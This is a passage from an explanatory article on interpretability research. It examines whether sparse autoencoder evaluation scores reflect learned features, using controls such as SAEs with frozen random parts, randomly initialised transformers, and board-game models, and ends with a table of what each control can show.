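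Results from Othello models may not carry over to language either. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) found that an Othello model had far more features active at once than language models do. In the model's late layers, the number of active latents was close to 128, the length of the activation vector. An SAE that relies on only a few latents being active might therefore do better on text than on Othello.

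### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

On ordinary language models, where nobody has the answer, Korznikov and colleagues turned to the second strategy. They trained SAEs in which some part kept its random starting values, and compared them with fully trained ones. An SAE's dictionary of directions is also called its decoder. There were three controls:

- In the frozen-decoder version, the directions stay random and only the encoder learns.
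- In the soft-frozen version, the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.
- In the frozen-encoder version, the weighted sums that activate the latents stay random. Training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.

If SAEs score well because they have learned a model's features, the controls should do much worse. The researchers' headline comparison, for BatchTopK SAEs on a middle layer of the language model Gemma 2 2B, uses whichever control did best on each test:

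| Test | Fully trained | Best control | Which control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretation | 0.90 | 0.87 | Soft-frozen |
| Probing with one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 | Frozen decoder |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | Soft-frozen |

The first score comes from the detection version of automated interpretation. In causal editing, researchers replace the latents for one thing with those for another, such as Paris with Tokyo, then check that the intended fact has changed in the model's output (Paris is now in Japan) and that others have not (people there still speak French).

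These results undermine the common argument that an SAE must have found a model's real features because it scores well. They are weaker evidence that training adds nothing. The frozen encoder is the most relevant control, because it fixes what each latent responds to, which is what a description has to predict. It did clearly worse than the trained SAE on the interpretation score, the test closest to readability, with only about 30 per cent of its latents scoring above 0.7.

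Soft-frozen directions also have more freedom than the name suggests. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a turn of 37 degrees. If $d_0$ is the starting direction and $v$ is any direction at right angles to it, the latent can move to

$$d = 0.8\, d_0 + 0.6\, v,$$

which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with $v$. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given true feature lying within 0.8 of any latent's starting point is less than one in $10^{315}$. That does rule out close matches. But every latent can still pick up a large component of a real feature, and training has every reason to make it do so.

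The frozen-decoder version, whose directions cannot move, suggests that this happens. It scored about 0.56 on causal editing, against 0.73 for the soft-frozen version, so the permitted movement made a large difference. Korznikov and colleagues also tried tighter limits, and with a minimum similarity of 0.95, causal editing fell only to 0.68. This supports their case, though a latent under that limit can still reach a similarity of 0.31 with a feature.

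Small gaps are also hard to interpret. Chanin repeated the one-latent probing test on a single SAE from the same layer of Gemma and found that two single runs must differ by about 0.035 before the difference is reliable. Korznikov and colleagues averaged three runs, which reduces the noise, but their probing gap of 0.03 was still not statistically significant. With only three runs, that result doesn't show that there is no difference. Across all their models and layers, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better at reconstruction in all 30 comparisons, at probing in 21 of 30 and at causal editing in 20 of 30.

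Another problem with the causal editing score is that an SAE that does nothing should still get about a half. The score averages success at changing the chosen fact with success at leaving others alone, and such an SAE should fail at the first and succeed at the second. On Llama 3 8B, a frozen-decoder SAE explained none of the variance and its probes did no better than chance, yet it scored 0.485 on causal editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. The controls on that model therefore had almost no room to do worse than the trained SAE.

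Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of current evaluation, not of SAEs themselves, and recommend that anyone who proposes a new SAE run the same controls. The closest result to a defence of the scores is Chanin's finding that, on planted data, probing scores tend to rise with true recovery. The two findings are compatible, because a metric can rank very different SAEs in roughly the right order and still give a random control close to the top score.

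### Randomly initialised transformers

Another control randomises the model the SAE is trained on, rather than the SAE itself. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version they replaced all the weights with random numbers of similar size, in another they kept the trained token vectors and replaced the rest, and in a third they used the model as it was before training. They then trained SAEs on each version and had a language model describe and test 100 latents from every SAE.

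For the largest model, the trained and random versions had overlapping scores. In small models, the random versions scored somewhat lower than the trained ones, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that the scores distinguished trained from random one-layer networks. Scores did fall to near chance in another control, which gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

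This last result shows that the random networks had kept information about which words were in their input. A network with random weights still receives the same vector each time "Tuesday" appears, and its later activations depend on that vector. If an SAE has a latent that is active on "Tuesday", the description "the word Tuesday" is short, correct and easy to test. The latent is interpretable by any ordinary standard and should score highly, but the high score doesn't show that the network learned anything.

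Heap and colleagues show with a simple case why random weights need not destroy structure. If the data are sums of a few directions, $x = Dz$, where $D$ holds the directions and $z$ their strengths, then multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)\,z.$$

A random matrix changes the directions but not their strengths, so the output is still a sparse sum. With the ball-sorter's two numbers, the matrix might send "red" to (1, 3) and "large" to (2, 1), and an SAE could look for those directions instead. In some of the researchers' experiments with word vectors, random networks even made the data look sparser. The researchers leave open whether preserving structure or adding it matters more in a random transformer.

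The trained and random models differed in the kinds of features found. The researchers measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained models the spread increased from layer to layer, as expected if later layers respond to more abstract things. In the random models, latents mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens. The researchers call this a rough measure, since a latent can respond to many tokens without being abstract, but it showed a difference that the average interpretation score did not. They also stress that they do not claim SAEs find nothing extra in trained models.

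In the board-game models, by contrast, the random-weight control scored close to zero on reconstruction. Heap and colleagues suggest that meaningful concepts in language tend to be rare and so suit an SAE, whereas useful concepts in chess need not be rare. The two groups also tested latents differently. Heap and colleagues accepted any description that worked, including "the word Tuesday". Karvonen and colleagues required latents to match the state of the board, which a network has to work out from the whole game because no single move in the transcript gives it. A random network can pass along its input, but it hasn't been trained to track the pieces. This suggests that random controls are most useful when the concept in question isn't already visible in the input.

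The table lists what each stand-in can establish. For the two random controls, a good result means the control scores clearly lower than the original.

| Stand-in | What a good result certifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Planted directions | The method finds features of the assumed form and frequency | Whether real features have that form, and whether anyone could read them |
| Networks built from known programs | The method finds the variables and steps of the planted program | Whether it works on freely trained networks, and whether another program fits as well |
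| Board-game models | Latents match facts about the position that researchers listed | Readable latents for facts not on the list, and whether the result holds for language |
| SAEs with random parts | The score depends on training the part that was frozen | Whether that training found the model's own features |
| Randomly initialised networks | The score depends on something the network learned | Whether a given reader can understand what it learned |
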